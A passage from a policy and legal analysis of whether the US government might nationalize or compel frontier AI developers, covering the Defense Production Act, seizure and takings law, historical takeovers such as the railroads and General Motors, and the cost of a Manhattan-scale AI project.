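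Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocked Republicans for the reversal. Support has also come from the left, as in Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in October.

A takeover still faces real opposition. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warned that nationalization would speed up a fusion of companies and government, and the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* made the free-market case the same month. But ideology no longer looks like much of a barrier to the government owning shares, though it may be a bigger barrier to the government running a company.

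Most of Cheng and Katzke's case depends on their remaining reason, which is that the government can get what it wants more easily without a takeover. They list thirteen sets of policy levers in four groups, and each set ranges from mild to severe. The last column of the table matches each example to the five decision rights.

| Group | Set of levers | Example | Decision right most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
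| Management | Oversight | Permanent government liaisons inside a developer, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants | Inspect |
| Management | Direct management | Government appointees on the board | Potentially all five |
| Management | Joint projects | A partnership to build models for the military | Set permitted uses |
| Operations | Limits on development | Government approval before large training runs | Start or stop training |
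| Operations | Limits on customers | Identity checks on buyers, as in banking | Approve release |
| Operations | Limits on uses | Licenses for particular applications | Set permitted uses |
| Operations | Limits on computing power | A government body that allocates large blocks of computing power | Start or stop training |
| Security | Staff | Security clearances for key researchers | None directly |
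| Security | Research | Classification of sensitive findings | None directly |
| Security | Cybersecurity | Mandatory practices for protecting model weights | Hold the weights |
| Security | Containment | A federal switch that can turn off an active system | Set permitted uses, in effect |
| Finance | Shares | A golden share with a veto over major decisions | Depends on the veto |
| Finance | Profits and taxes | A windfall tax on AI companies | None |

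Cheng and Katzke also give three illustrative scenarios, set in 2027, 2029 and 2035. Consistent with their argument about size, the government buys a company outright in only one of them, and that company is a biotechnology startup whose AI could help people design targeted viruses.

The main weakness of soft nationalization as a prediction is that it rules out little. Almost anything a government does to an AI company counts as one of its levers. One lever would even merge the leading developers into a single federal agency, which is close to Aschenbrenner's project. Cheng and Katzke interpret him as predicting that the government would nationalize all frontier research, but he mostly expected a joint venture. Their disagreement is therefore narrower than it appears from the labels, and is more about whether the developers would be merged than whether the government would own them.

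### Escalation in stages

The Cairo Review's June 2026 analysis lists government controls in the order they are likely to be introduced, which makes the prediction easier to test. The first stage is visibility, which requires developers to report incidents and large computing clusters and to submit models for evaluation. The second is conditional permission, which adds government approval for some deployments, limits on publishing weights, and access schemes for trusted users. The third is operational integration, which brings classified development, secure facilities, and priority access to chips and power, with seizure as the last resort.

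Four triggers could push Washington toward operational integration or further:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold, for example by finding unknown software flaws or pursuing long research projects by itself, especially if its own developer considers general release unsafe. Mythos was an early case.
- Officials lose visibility, because they learn of a major training run or a jump in capability too late, or can't evaluate it independently.
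- The military comes to depend on frontier models for work such as cyber operations or targeting, and demands assured access and the power to override the developer.
- A geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, appears to threaten the American advantage.

Military dependence was already growing by June, when press reports described the National Security Agency using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Other events have followed the order less neatly. The government restricted Fable 5 and, as Tom's Hardware reports, delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 while pre-release access was still voluntary on paper, so it was exercising some conditional permission before it had made visibility mandatory. The stages are more useful as a ranking of how demanding each power is than as a timetable. The Cairo Review itself predicts that control will advance more through improvised responses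 to crises than through legislation.

The risk of losing foreign customers may also slow the escalation. If Washington can restrict an American model without explaining why, those customers have a reason to choose Chinese models that they can download and keep. Developers, however, may be accelerating it. When their leaders compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons, they strengthen the case for treating their companies as weapons makers. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejects the comparison, saying that he recommends his chips to his family but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody. He has a commercial interest in rejecting it, because Nvidia would lose business if governments controlled its chips like uranium.

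### What executives say and what they stand to gain

Karp has given the bluntest warnings, and his reasons have changed over the year. Gizmodo reported that in March, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, he used a slur for people who doubt that the government would take their company. In June he told an interviewer that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the frontier developers, and that he had been warning technology leaders for six months. He blamed executives who say AI caused layoffs they would have made anyway, because this makes the public angrier.

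That month he also told CNBC that full nationalization would be the left's mainstream position within two years, according to *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin summarizes this as full nationalization in two years, which is a much bolder claim.

By September, Karp's argument was about liability. Cailian Press reports him saying that the developers must be nationalized because otherwise every one of his customers would sue him. Novak (2026), in *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability*, explains that Karp believes the developers want the government to cap what they owe when their models cause harm, and that only nationalization could really achieve this. Karp's argument is at least as much an attack on the developers as a forecast of a takeover.

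Karp's company, Palantir, has commercial interests on several sides of this issue. It uses Anthropic's Claude in its products, and Fortune (2026) reported in March that it would face a costly rebuild if the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. Karp therefore had a reason to want developers to accept the government's terms. SiliconANGLE's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn't hold back in interview* (2026) describes a July interview, meant to cover Palantir's deal with Nvidia, in which he also complained that the prices AI developers charge are a "wealth tax" on businesses. His advice on layoffs is less persuasive because he had announced a plan to cut his own workforce from 4,100 to 3,600 while growing revenue tenfold, as Fortune (2026) recalled in June.

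Sam Altman's best-known remark is milder. OpenAI's chief executive said in early March that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", and that this had long seemed so to him. Cassel adds in *Sam Altman wonders* that Altman may not think such a project is likely, and that he called for a close partnership between governments and developers. Because the remark is about what would be good, it is weak evidence about whether a takeover will happen.

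Altman also had something to gain from closer ties. He had privately pitched a government stake to officials before Sanders announced his bill, and OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Lichtenberg. OpenAI later discussed giving the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. The government would be a valuable shareholder because it could regulate OpenAI's rivals, buy its products and rescue it.

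These executives know more than most outsiders about what officials ask for in private, so their statements deserve some weight. But executives can also warn about nationalization to persuade a rival to comply, or offer shares to avoid something worse. I put much more weight on what the government has done.

### Where the camps part

Aschenbrenner, Cheng and Katzke, and The Cairo Review all expect AI to keep improving and the US government to increase its control over it. They disagree about whether the government can get what it needs while several companies keep developing frontier AI separately. Cheng and Katzke think it can in nearly all scenarios, by using a combination of policy levers. The Cairo Review agrees, except in a crisis. Aschenbrenner thinks it cannot, because no private company could withstand the full force of Chinese espionage and regulation is too slow when the situation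 changes every week.

If Chinese spies stole the weights of a leading model from a company that had followed every security rule, the US government's response would be good evidence of which view is right. Stricter rules and more inspectors would support Cheng and Katzke's view, while moving the researchers and chips of several companies to one guarded site would support Aschenbrenner's.

Aschenbrenner's prediction can be checked at the end of 2028. It will have failed if at least two American companies still make their own decisions about frontier training runs, and it will have come true if Congress has funded a single program and nobody outside it can get enough chips for such a run. Neither result depends on how much of the companies the government owns.

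The evidence from 2026 favors the view that the government will influence developers by means short of a takeover. Officials responded to Mythos and the Hugging Face breach with voluntary testing, restrictions on release and talk of taking shares in developers, but they did not merge any of them. This was a fairly weak test, however, because Aschenbrenner expected a merger only once scientists and officials broadly agreed that superintelligence was imminent, and they do not agree on that yet.

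Faster progress would not clearly help Aschenbrenner's case. It would make separate rules for each company look too slow, but it would also leave less time to build a merged laboratory, and he concedes that the government may not realise what is happening until AI is already rapidly improving itself. Officials would then probably have to work through the existing companies, using whatever orders they could issue quickly.

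## What US law lets the government compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) would probably give a US president the quickest way to issue orders to an AI developer. In September 2026, President Trump cited it as proof that the government can already rein in AI. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reports experts' warning that nobody has tried such tools on frontier models. Working out what the act allows therefore mostly means reading its text and guessing how judges would apply it.

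Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote the most careful analysis of what the Defense Production Act lets the government compel from an AI developer, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against the company. He concludes that the government's power under the act depends on what it demands. The government would use the same section of the law to order a company to serve the Pentagon first or to retrain a model, but the first order is routine and the second might well fail.

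### What remains of the act

Congress passed the DPA during the Korean War with seven kinds of authority, including powers to requisition property and fix wages and prices. It let four expire in 1953, including the requisition power, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Titles I, III and VII remain.

Title I is the part that compels. Its main provision, 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), contains three powers:

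- Priority: the president can require a company to perform defense contracts and orders ahead of all its other work. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software.
- Compelled acceptance: the president can require any company he finds capable to accept a contract and perform it.
- Allocation: the president can decide who gets materials, facilities and services, how much they get and on what terms, if he thinks national defense calls for it.

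The government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used it since. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration used Title I's broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic.

The section exempts contracts of employment, so an order can bind a developer but cannot stop its engineers from resigning. The act doesn't let the president choose a company's managers either. In November 2026, Pentagon officials reportedly considered using it to reinstate Jensen Huang at Nvidia. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* notes that the law does not allow this, although one official thought it could force Nvidia to shift production. Willfully disobeying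 a Title I order is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is too small to matter to a frontier developer, but an executive deciding whether to refuse an order would probably take the prison term seriously.

Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of something the military needs. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Trump administration turned to DPA funding in October 2026 to raise fuel output, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports. Title III could also pay for a secure data center or chip production, but a developer can turn the money down. The sums are also modest by the industry's standards. The DPA's fund can carry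 over at most $750 million in unspent money each year, and purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single shortfall normally need an act of Congress.

President Biden used Title VII's power to gather information on AI. Section 4.2 of his Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, covered companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models or intended to. They had to report on their training runs, who held the model weights and how they guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find out what harm it could do. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data came mainly from biological sequences. Anyone who acquired a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. Commerce proposed quarterly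 reporting in September 2024, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

The Biden order affected only one of the five decision rights, inspection, and only by questionnaire. It did not let officials enter a laboratory or stop a training run. But it set a legal precedent for applying the DPA to AI, and Rozenshtein thinks it would now be harder for a developer to argue that the act does not cover AI at all.

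Title VII also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives companies that follow them a defense against antitrust suits. The government used this power during the pandemic to let rival suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. An agreement among AI developers to slow down together might qualify if officials accepted that a slower pace served national defense. This would be an unusual use of a production law, but it is the only part of the act that could give a company more time.

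### An order to serve the government first

If the Pentagon already buys access to a model on ordinary terms and wants its requests to run before everyone else's in a crisis, it can put a priority rating on its order.

The government's case is very strong, since Title I exists to give it priority over other customers and the company regularly sells this product. The Commerce Department regulation that lists when a supplier may reject a rated order, 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), offers the developer little help. It lets a company refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms, but here the buyer accepts them. If other customers sue over the delays, the act protects the company from damages for obeying the order.

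The order is weaker if the Pentagon wants a model that the developer has never released. The same regulation lets a supplier refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A developer that keeps its best model for internal research could use this exception, but one that has given a few dozen selected customers access probably could not. A limited release made for safety reasons could therefore remove a company's best ground for refusal. Commerce could also override the exception, because each ground for rejection in that part of the regulation applies only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce".

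Priority orders leave the developer to decide what to train and what to forbid, but they can still undermine a safety plan by using up limited computing power. If the government's orders take up enough of it, the company may cut the share that goes to safety research, which earns no revenue.

### An order to supply the model without the usage policy

Rozenshtein thought Hegseth most likely meant to demand that the Pentagon get the same model as other customers, but without the contract terms that rule out particular uses.

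The government and the company would disagree about what the product is. The government would argue that it is ordering something the company already makes, because the weights and abilities are identical and only the paperwork differs. The company would reply that its restrictions are part of the service, that it sells nobody an unrestricted version, and that the government is therefore ordering a new product.

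If the government relied on its priority power, the same regulation would be an obstacle, because a buyer who rejects the usage policy is refusing the seller's regular terms. Commerce could override that objection. The allocation power would work better for the government, since the statute lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he chooses. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer whom Rozenshtein quotes, thinks neither side's argument is certain to win. Rozenshtein believes the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government.

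The Commerce Department's own rules may slightly weaken the government's case for using allocation, because they reserve it for shortages that priority orders cannot fix. Access to a commercial model is not scarce in the way copper was in 1951, since the Pentagon could buy as much as it liked if it accepted the terms. To use allocation under those rules, officials would have to describe a disagreement about terms as a shortage of supply. They could argue that unrestricted access is what is scarce, or they could rewrite the rules, but a judge would probably notice either move.

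If the government won, it would have the right to decide how the model may be used for government work. The model's training would not change, so the model might still refuse some requests, which leads to the next order.

### An order to retrain the model

Here the government orders the developer to retrain the model until it stops refusing tasks such as selecting targets without human approval. The order would change post-training, and therefore the alignment work done there.

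The government's best argument comes from the act's definition of services, which includes the development of a critical technology item. Retraining is a kind of development, and the company can plainly do it. Baker notes that agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency have taken the view that they can make companies accept contracts for things they do not normally produce.

The company has more to work with than in the two previous cases:

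- The regulation lets suppliers reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", and a model with its limits removed looks much more like a new product than a model with a different contract. Baker himself argues that if Congress had meant to compel new products, the law ought to state it clearly.
- Under the major questions doctrine, courts doubt that Congress handed over a power of vast economic or political importance in vague language. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.
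- Under the First Amendment, the government generally cannot force people to express views they reject. If choosing how a model answers is an editorial decision, an order to strip out its limits compels speech.

None of these arguments is certain to work. The major questions doctrine fits the DPA less well than most laws, because Congress clearly meant to let presidents direct industry. The free-speech argument is new. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle goes. The "service not performed" argument depends on what the company has done before. Anthropic has sold national-security customers special versions of Claude that refuse less often when handling classified material, so it could hardly claim that it never adapts a model for the government.

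The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order this, finding that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give it. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old procedural statute that fills gaps in other laws, whereas the DPA directly grants a power to compel. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the government would have a stronger legal case than it did against Apple, though judges might still be reluctant to make a company build something that conflicts with its product.

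The retraining order's main legal weakness is that the statute does not address new products, and a court might never reach the constitutional questions. The order would also be hard to carry out. The engineers who understand the model best could resign, and officials would have trouble telling a sincere attempt at retraining from a half-hearted one. Officials might prefer to demand the weights and hire their own engineers. That would avoid most of the speech problem, but a developer that sells only access to its model could argue that it does not supply weights.

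### An order to give one project the computing power

The president could also apply allocation to a developer's suppliers, by ordering cloud companies to reserve their largest clusters for a single project and refuse other customers who want to train frontier models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* relies on something like this to stop anyone outside the project from training such a model.

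This comes closest to what Congress had in mind in 1950, because chips are materials, data centers are facilities, and both are in short supply. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a "set-aside" makes a supplier reserve capacity for defense orders, an "allotment" caps how much anyone may use for a given purpose, and a "directive" can require a company to stop making something or to divert a facility to another use. A directive forbidding a training run would give the government the first decision right on the list without a new law.

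The excluded developers could reply that section 4511(b) forbids the president to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the military's needs would otherwise cause serious disruption. (The Congressional Research Service describes this finding as a condition on Title I as a whole, but the statute requires it only for controlling civilian distribution.) Commerce also promises in its rules to spread the burden fairly and not to make any company give up a disproportionate share of its civilian market, and cutting every rival off from frontier training would be extremely disproportionate.

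The major questions doctrine is probably a greater legal risk to this order than the scarcity finding, which a president could write in a page. The order would end competition in one of the country's largest industries, whereas copper rationing left the makers of pots and cars in business. The government could improve its chances in court by asking for less. For example, reserving 30% of capacity for a defense project would look like ordinary wartime rationing and might still decide who leads in AI.

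A developer that lost its cloud contract this way might receive nothing for it. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's whole output for a year, and a customer with a valuable contract for some of that steel sued. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, and owed the customer no compensation.

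### Why an untested power can work as a threat

If the government issued an order, Bullock expects the developer would comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. If the order required a copy of the weights, the developer might have to hand it over before a judge ruled, and winning in court later could not guarantee that nobody had kept a copy.

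A credible threat can change what a company does, so Hegseth did not need a ruling in his favor. Baker says more generally that the availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage" to get a result by consultation. If the company's lawyers put its chance of winning at 70%, it still faces a 30% chance of a precedent that would bind it in every later dispute. While the case runs, its customers worry, its executives face possible prosecution, and rivals that have accepted the Pentagon's terms take the work. Even a company that thinks the law is on its side may therefore prefer to concede on one contract.

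The government also has a reason to avoid court. If it lost, every developer would know that it couldn't legally carry out the threat. Until a judge rules, officials can use the same threat against one company after another. The legal uncertainty is therefore likely to last, and safety planners can't wait for the courts to resolve it. A written policy on which demands the company would fight is more useful, especially if managers agree on it before the Pentagon makes a demand.

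### The expiry date

Most of the DPA is temporary law. Those provisions lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Congress then moved their expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 2004 of the autumn's stopgap spending act extended it to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the act became law in early September.

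As of early December 2026, Congress had not renewed the DPA beyond December 11. In July the House passed a defense policy bill that would extend it through 2031 (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward combining that bill with another stopgap funding bill, but the package was still under negotiation (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026). *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes a senator who expected a stopgap lasting until February or March. Since the last stopgap also extended the DPA, another short extension seems more likely than a long lapse. A separate House bill would renew the act but limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters.

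During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, though they can arguably keep placing rated orders under contracts that already carry a rating. A lapse might therefore change nothing for a developer with a rated contract for flexible quantities. For other developers, it would remove the threat for a few weeks. Congress has always revived the act, so a plan that covers several years should assume it is in force.

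### Other statutes

Export controls are the strongest alternative for stopping a release. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States. In January 2025 the department issued a rule covering the weights of the most capable closed models, and withdrew it that May. A strict version of such a rule could keep a model from foreign customers and from some of the developer's own researchers. It couldn't make the company supply anything, and the controls generally stop applying to technology once it is lawfully published.

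Secrecy orders are much narrower. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if publication would harm national security. Orders last for a year at a time, except during wars and national emergencies. They apply to inventions in patent applications, and developers can keep their most valuable training methods as trade secrets without ever filing an application.

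The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A president could use it against a developer's foreign investors or cloud customers. The act exempts "informational materials", but it is unclear whether model weights qualify. It allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only of foreign-owned property. The tariff ruling, which concerned this act, also makes courts less likely to accept an inventive reading of it.

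### Seizing a company and paying for it

None of these laws lets a president simply take over a developer, and the leading case on whether he can do so without a law is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, with the Korean War under way and a strike about to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on and run the mills for the government. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure.

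Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence. He thought that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. Truman's power was at its weakest because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes in 1947.

A president who seized an AI developer today would probably be in a similar position. In 1952 the DPA still contained its requisition title, and the government's lawyers admitted that Truman had not used it because they considered its procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let that title expire a year later. A developer would argue that Congress has taken the power away. The government would answer that letting a law lapse counts as congressional silence, which would put the president in Jackson's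 middle category, where presidential power is uncertain.

One old seizure power is still in force under a section of the Selective Service Act of 1948, now 50 U.S.C. 3816. It lets the president place compulsory orders for articles that Congress has approved exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic program, and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses. Congress wrote the section for factories, and it would apply more clearly to a model built only for the military, with its own line in the defense budget, than to a general-purpose model that millions of civilians use. A new statute would settle the matter, and Congress might pass one quickly in an emergency.

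The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, even if the seizure is lawful. This applies to temporary control too. The government took over a coal mine in 1943 to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Supreme Court made it pay for losses caused by its operation of the mine. The court also held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, which matters for companies whose main assets are model weights and training methods.

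Compensation offers limited protection because the government can take the property first and pay later. *Monsanto* also established that an owner who can sue for payment generally can't get a court order to stop the taking. A developer with a safety plan would therefore be paid years after the decisions it cared about had been made.

The amount of compensation would be hard to predict. Courts normally award the market value of what the owner lost, regardless of what the property is worth to the government. Taking a whole company the size of OpenAI could mean paying hundreds of billions of dollars. If officials took only a copy of the weights, the developer could keep selling access to its model, and a court would have to work out how much the developer had lost by no longer being the only one to hold the weights.

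## What past takeovers and state projects show

The law doesn't settle how the US government would behave if it took control of an AI developer, so the best evidence is how it has treated other industries. Thomas Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009* covers dozens of takeovers. It counts any clear shift in ownership or control, which is a suitable definition here because the question is who would make the decisions. Hanna openly favors public ownership and wrote the history to argue for nationalizing fossil fuel companies, so the dates and terms he gives are more useful than his conclusion that policymakers have never hesitated to nationalize.

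The table adds two cases that he doesn't cover, the atomic bomb project and the government's 2025 stake in Intel.

| Case | Trigger | Legal basis | Speed | Who decided | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917 | Wartime disorder and a threatened strike | A 1916 army spending law | Eight months after the US entered the war | Government; companies kept title | Until 1920 |
| Atomic bomb, 1942 | Fear of a German bomb | Presidential approval and army funds | About three years from the first warnings | Army, through contractors | Until 1946, then a civilian agency |
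| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Near collapse | A housing law passed that July | Under six weeks after the law | Government conservator | More than ten years |
| AIG, 2008 | Near collapse | The Federal Reserve's emergency lending power | Days | New chief executive; trustees voted the shares | Until 2012 |
| General Motors, 2009 | Shortage of cash | The 2008 bailout law and a bankruptcy court | About six months after the first loan was agreed | Treasury chose the leadership; managers ran the business | Until 2013 |
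| Intel, 2025 | A struggling company with unpaid federal grants | Existing grant programs | About two weeks after Trump attacked its chief executive | Intel's board | No end date |

### Why the government stepped in

Most of these companies were failing. The railroads were short of money and badly maintained, and some refused to work with the board meant to coordinate wartime traffic. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about 40% of American mortgages when the housing market fell. General Motors had no plan for bankruptcy even as it ran out of cash. The leading AI developers can still raise money, so these cases are weak evidence of whether a government would take over a healthy one. But OpenAI expected a large loss in 2026, and a developer whose investors stopped funding it might ask the federal government for help, as General Motors did.

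A company could also lose control by refusing to obey government orders. During the Second World War, Sewell Avery, chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, rejected orders from the federal labor board. In April 1944 President Roosevelt had the company's main Chicago facility seized, and soldiers removed Avery from his office. A 1943 law had given such seizures a clear legal basis, but it lapsed after the war. An AI developer that defied an order today would therefore be better protected than Montgomery Ward was, unless Congress passed a similar law.

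Radio is the closest of Hanna's cases to AI, because it was a young technology that the military valued. A 1912 law allowed the president to take over radio in wartime, and Wilson invoked that law on the day the United States entered the First World War. The Navy took over about 50 commercial stations and shut down the rest, along with all amateur stations. It later bought patents and equipment from two major companies. If a government reserved all the large computing clusters for one AI project, it would shut out everyone else in a similar way.

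The government moved fastest when Congress had already authorized the takeover. Wilson took control of the telephone and telegraph networks six days after signing a resolution that allowed it. Truman had no such statute when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and he had to give them up within two months. A new law allowing a president to take over an AI developer in an emergency would therefore be a much better warning sign than speeches about nationalization.

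AIG is a partial exception, because the Federal Reserve used an old lending power to demand nearly 80% of the company. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Fed had no right to the shares but awarded the shareholders nothing. An appeals court later threw out that ruling, years after the government had given up control of AIG.

### Who made the decisions, and for how long

The government mostly kept the people who already knew how to run the business. When it seized the railroads again in December 1943, it made railroad presidents colonels and put them in charge of seven regions. Little changed apart from wages, and the owners had their companies back within 19 days. In 2009 the Obama administration required General Motors' chief executive to resign as a condition of its help, but did not try to run the factories. A government that took over an AI developer would probably also keep most of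 the engineers and managers. The chief executive, who has the authority to delay a training run, would be less secure.

In the 2008 rescues, the government's control of a company often did not match its ownership stake. The government ran Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as conservator, but when Hanna wrote, more than a decade later, it had still not exercised its warrant for about 80% of their common stock. One explanation he cites is that officials did not want to appear to own the two companies or add trillions of dollars to the national debt. The government took 36% of Citigroup, then agreed to vote its shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders on most matters.

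The government's stake in Intel is closer to its stake in Citigroup. In August 2025, the government paid $8.9 billion for just under 10% of Intel, using grants already awarded but not yet paid. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip manufacturing business. The warrant discourages Intel from selling that business. A similar warrant in an AI developer could be tied to a safety commitment, although the Intel deal included no such commitment.

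The railroad takeover also weakens the argument that AI companies are too expensive to take over. Railroads made up about a twelfth of the American economy in 1917, and the government took control of them without buying them. It guaranteed the companies their average operating income over the three years to June 1917, which had been good years, and the expected lawsuits never came. Shareholders in a profitable AI developer might accept similar terms, but those terms would do nothing for safety staff who objected to the government's plans. The same formula would pay a loss-making developer nothing, so its owners would have more reason to sue.

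Most of the companies returned to private ownership, but some changes made under state control lasted. Rival telephone operations merged during the war and stayed merged. The Navy refused to return radio to its former owners because of their foreign connections, and the industry passed to a new American company, RCA. If a government merged several AI developers and later sold the combined company, it might leave one company where there had been competitors.

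Atomic energy stayed under state control much longer. In 1946 Congress created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to take over from the Army, and private companies could not own reactors until 1954. The bomb project had no previous owners demanding their business back, and few people wanted a private market in atomic bombs. AI developers have private owners, so the government would face more pressure to return a company it took over. But it could return the company and keep a copy of its model weights.

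### What happened to staff and safety practice

During the First World War, the US government took over the railroads and the telephone and telegraph networks, but it treated their workers very differently. Railroad workers received higher wages, and their unions wanted public ownership to continue. The postmaster general, who ran the telephone and telegraph networks, held wages down and opposed collective bargaining. Service got worse, workers went on strike and organized labor turned against government control. AI researchers can change jobs more easily than telephone operators could, so the choice of official to run an AI developer might matter even more.

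The clearest takeover on safety grounds was that of US airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Private companies had run it with badly paid staff, very high turnover and frequent rule violations. Congress made it a federal job that November, and the new agency recruited and trained about 60,000 people in its first year. The government could replace screeners on that scale because it could train new ones quickly, but it could not replace a few hundred leading AI researchers in the same way.

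Safety practice in the bomb project depended heavily on the contractor. DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, insisted on about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had planned. The extra channels saved the first reactor in 1944, when an unexpected by-product stopped its chain reaction. At Los Alamos, which the University of California ran for the Army, physicists brought plutonium close to a chain reaction by hand. Two of them died after accidents in 1945 and 1946, and the laboratory switched to remote control only after the second accident. Both sites worked for the same general under the same pressure, so a cautious company can keep some of its habits inside a state project.

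The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split those jobs between two agencies, 28 years after creating the commission. A single AI agency that both built models and judged their safety would have the same conflict of interest.

### How large a Manhattan Project would be today

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about 0.4% of US GDP in their most expensive year (Stine, 2009, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*). Official data reported in JEC Republicans' *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026) put GDP at an annual rate of $33.01 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, so the same share today would be about $132 billion a year. The later revision in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) barely changes this.

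Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, plan up to $828 billion in capital spending in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. That is 2.5% of GDP, about 6.3 times the Manhattan Project's share. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion.

The comparison is rough because these budgets also pay for warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and buildings abroad. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows that Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter. But even with all of Amazon's spending excluded, the other four companies would be spending about 4.6 times the Manhattan Project's share.

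Private AI funding has only recently reached the scale of large state projects. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) put Manhattan-scale funding, 0.4% of GDP, at about $80 billion a year and judged an AI effort of that size to be effectively beyond the private sector's means. No AI laboratory then had even several billion dollars a year. Six years later, a government offering that much would be a fairly modest investor by the industry's standards, but it could add the legal power to make competitors pool their chips.

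In July 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that a national project combining pooled resources and spending could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 computing operations by the end of 2027 (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). That would be about 500 times the largest run at the time of the estimate and 10,000 times the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

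This figure comes from two estimates. The first is based on assumed spending of $244 billion a year for three years, or 0.8% of GDP, the share that went to all of NASA at Apollo's peak. Four-fifths of the money would buy chips, whose performance per dollar would improve 30% a year. Running those chips for 100 days at 40% of their full capacity gives about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. The second estimate is based on projected Nvidia sales and the assumption that most American AI chips went to the project. This gives the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips (a standard AI chip of 2023) and about 3 × 10^29 operations.

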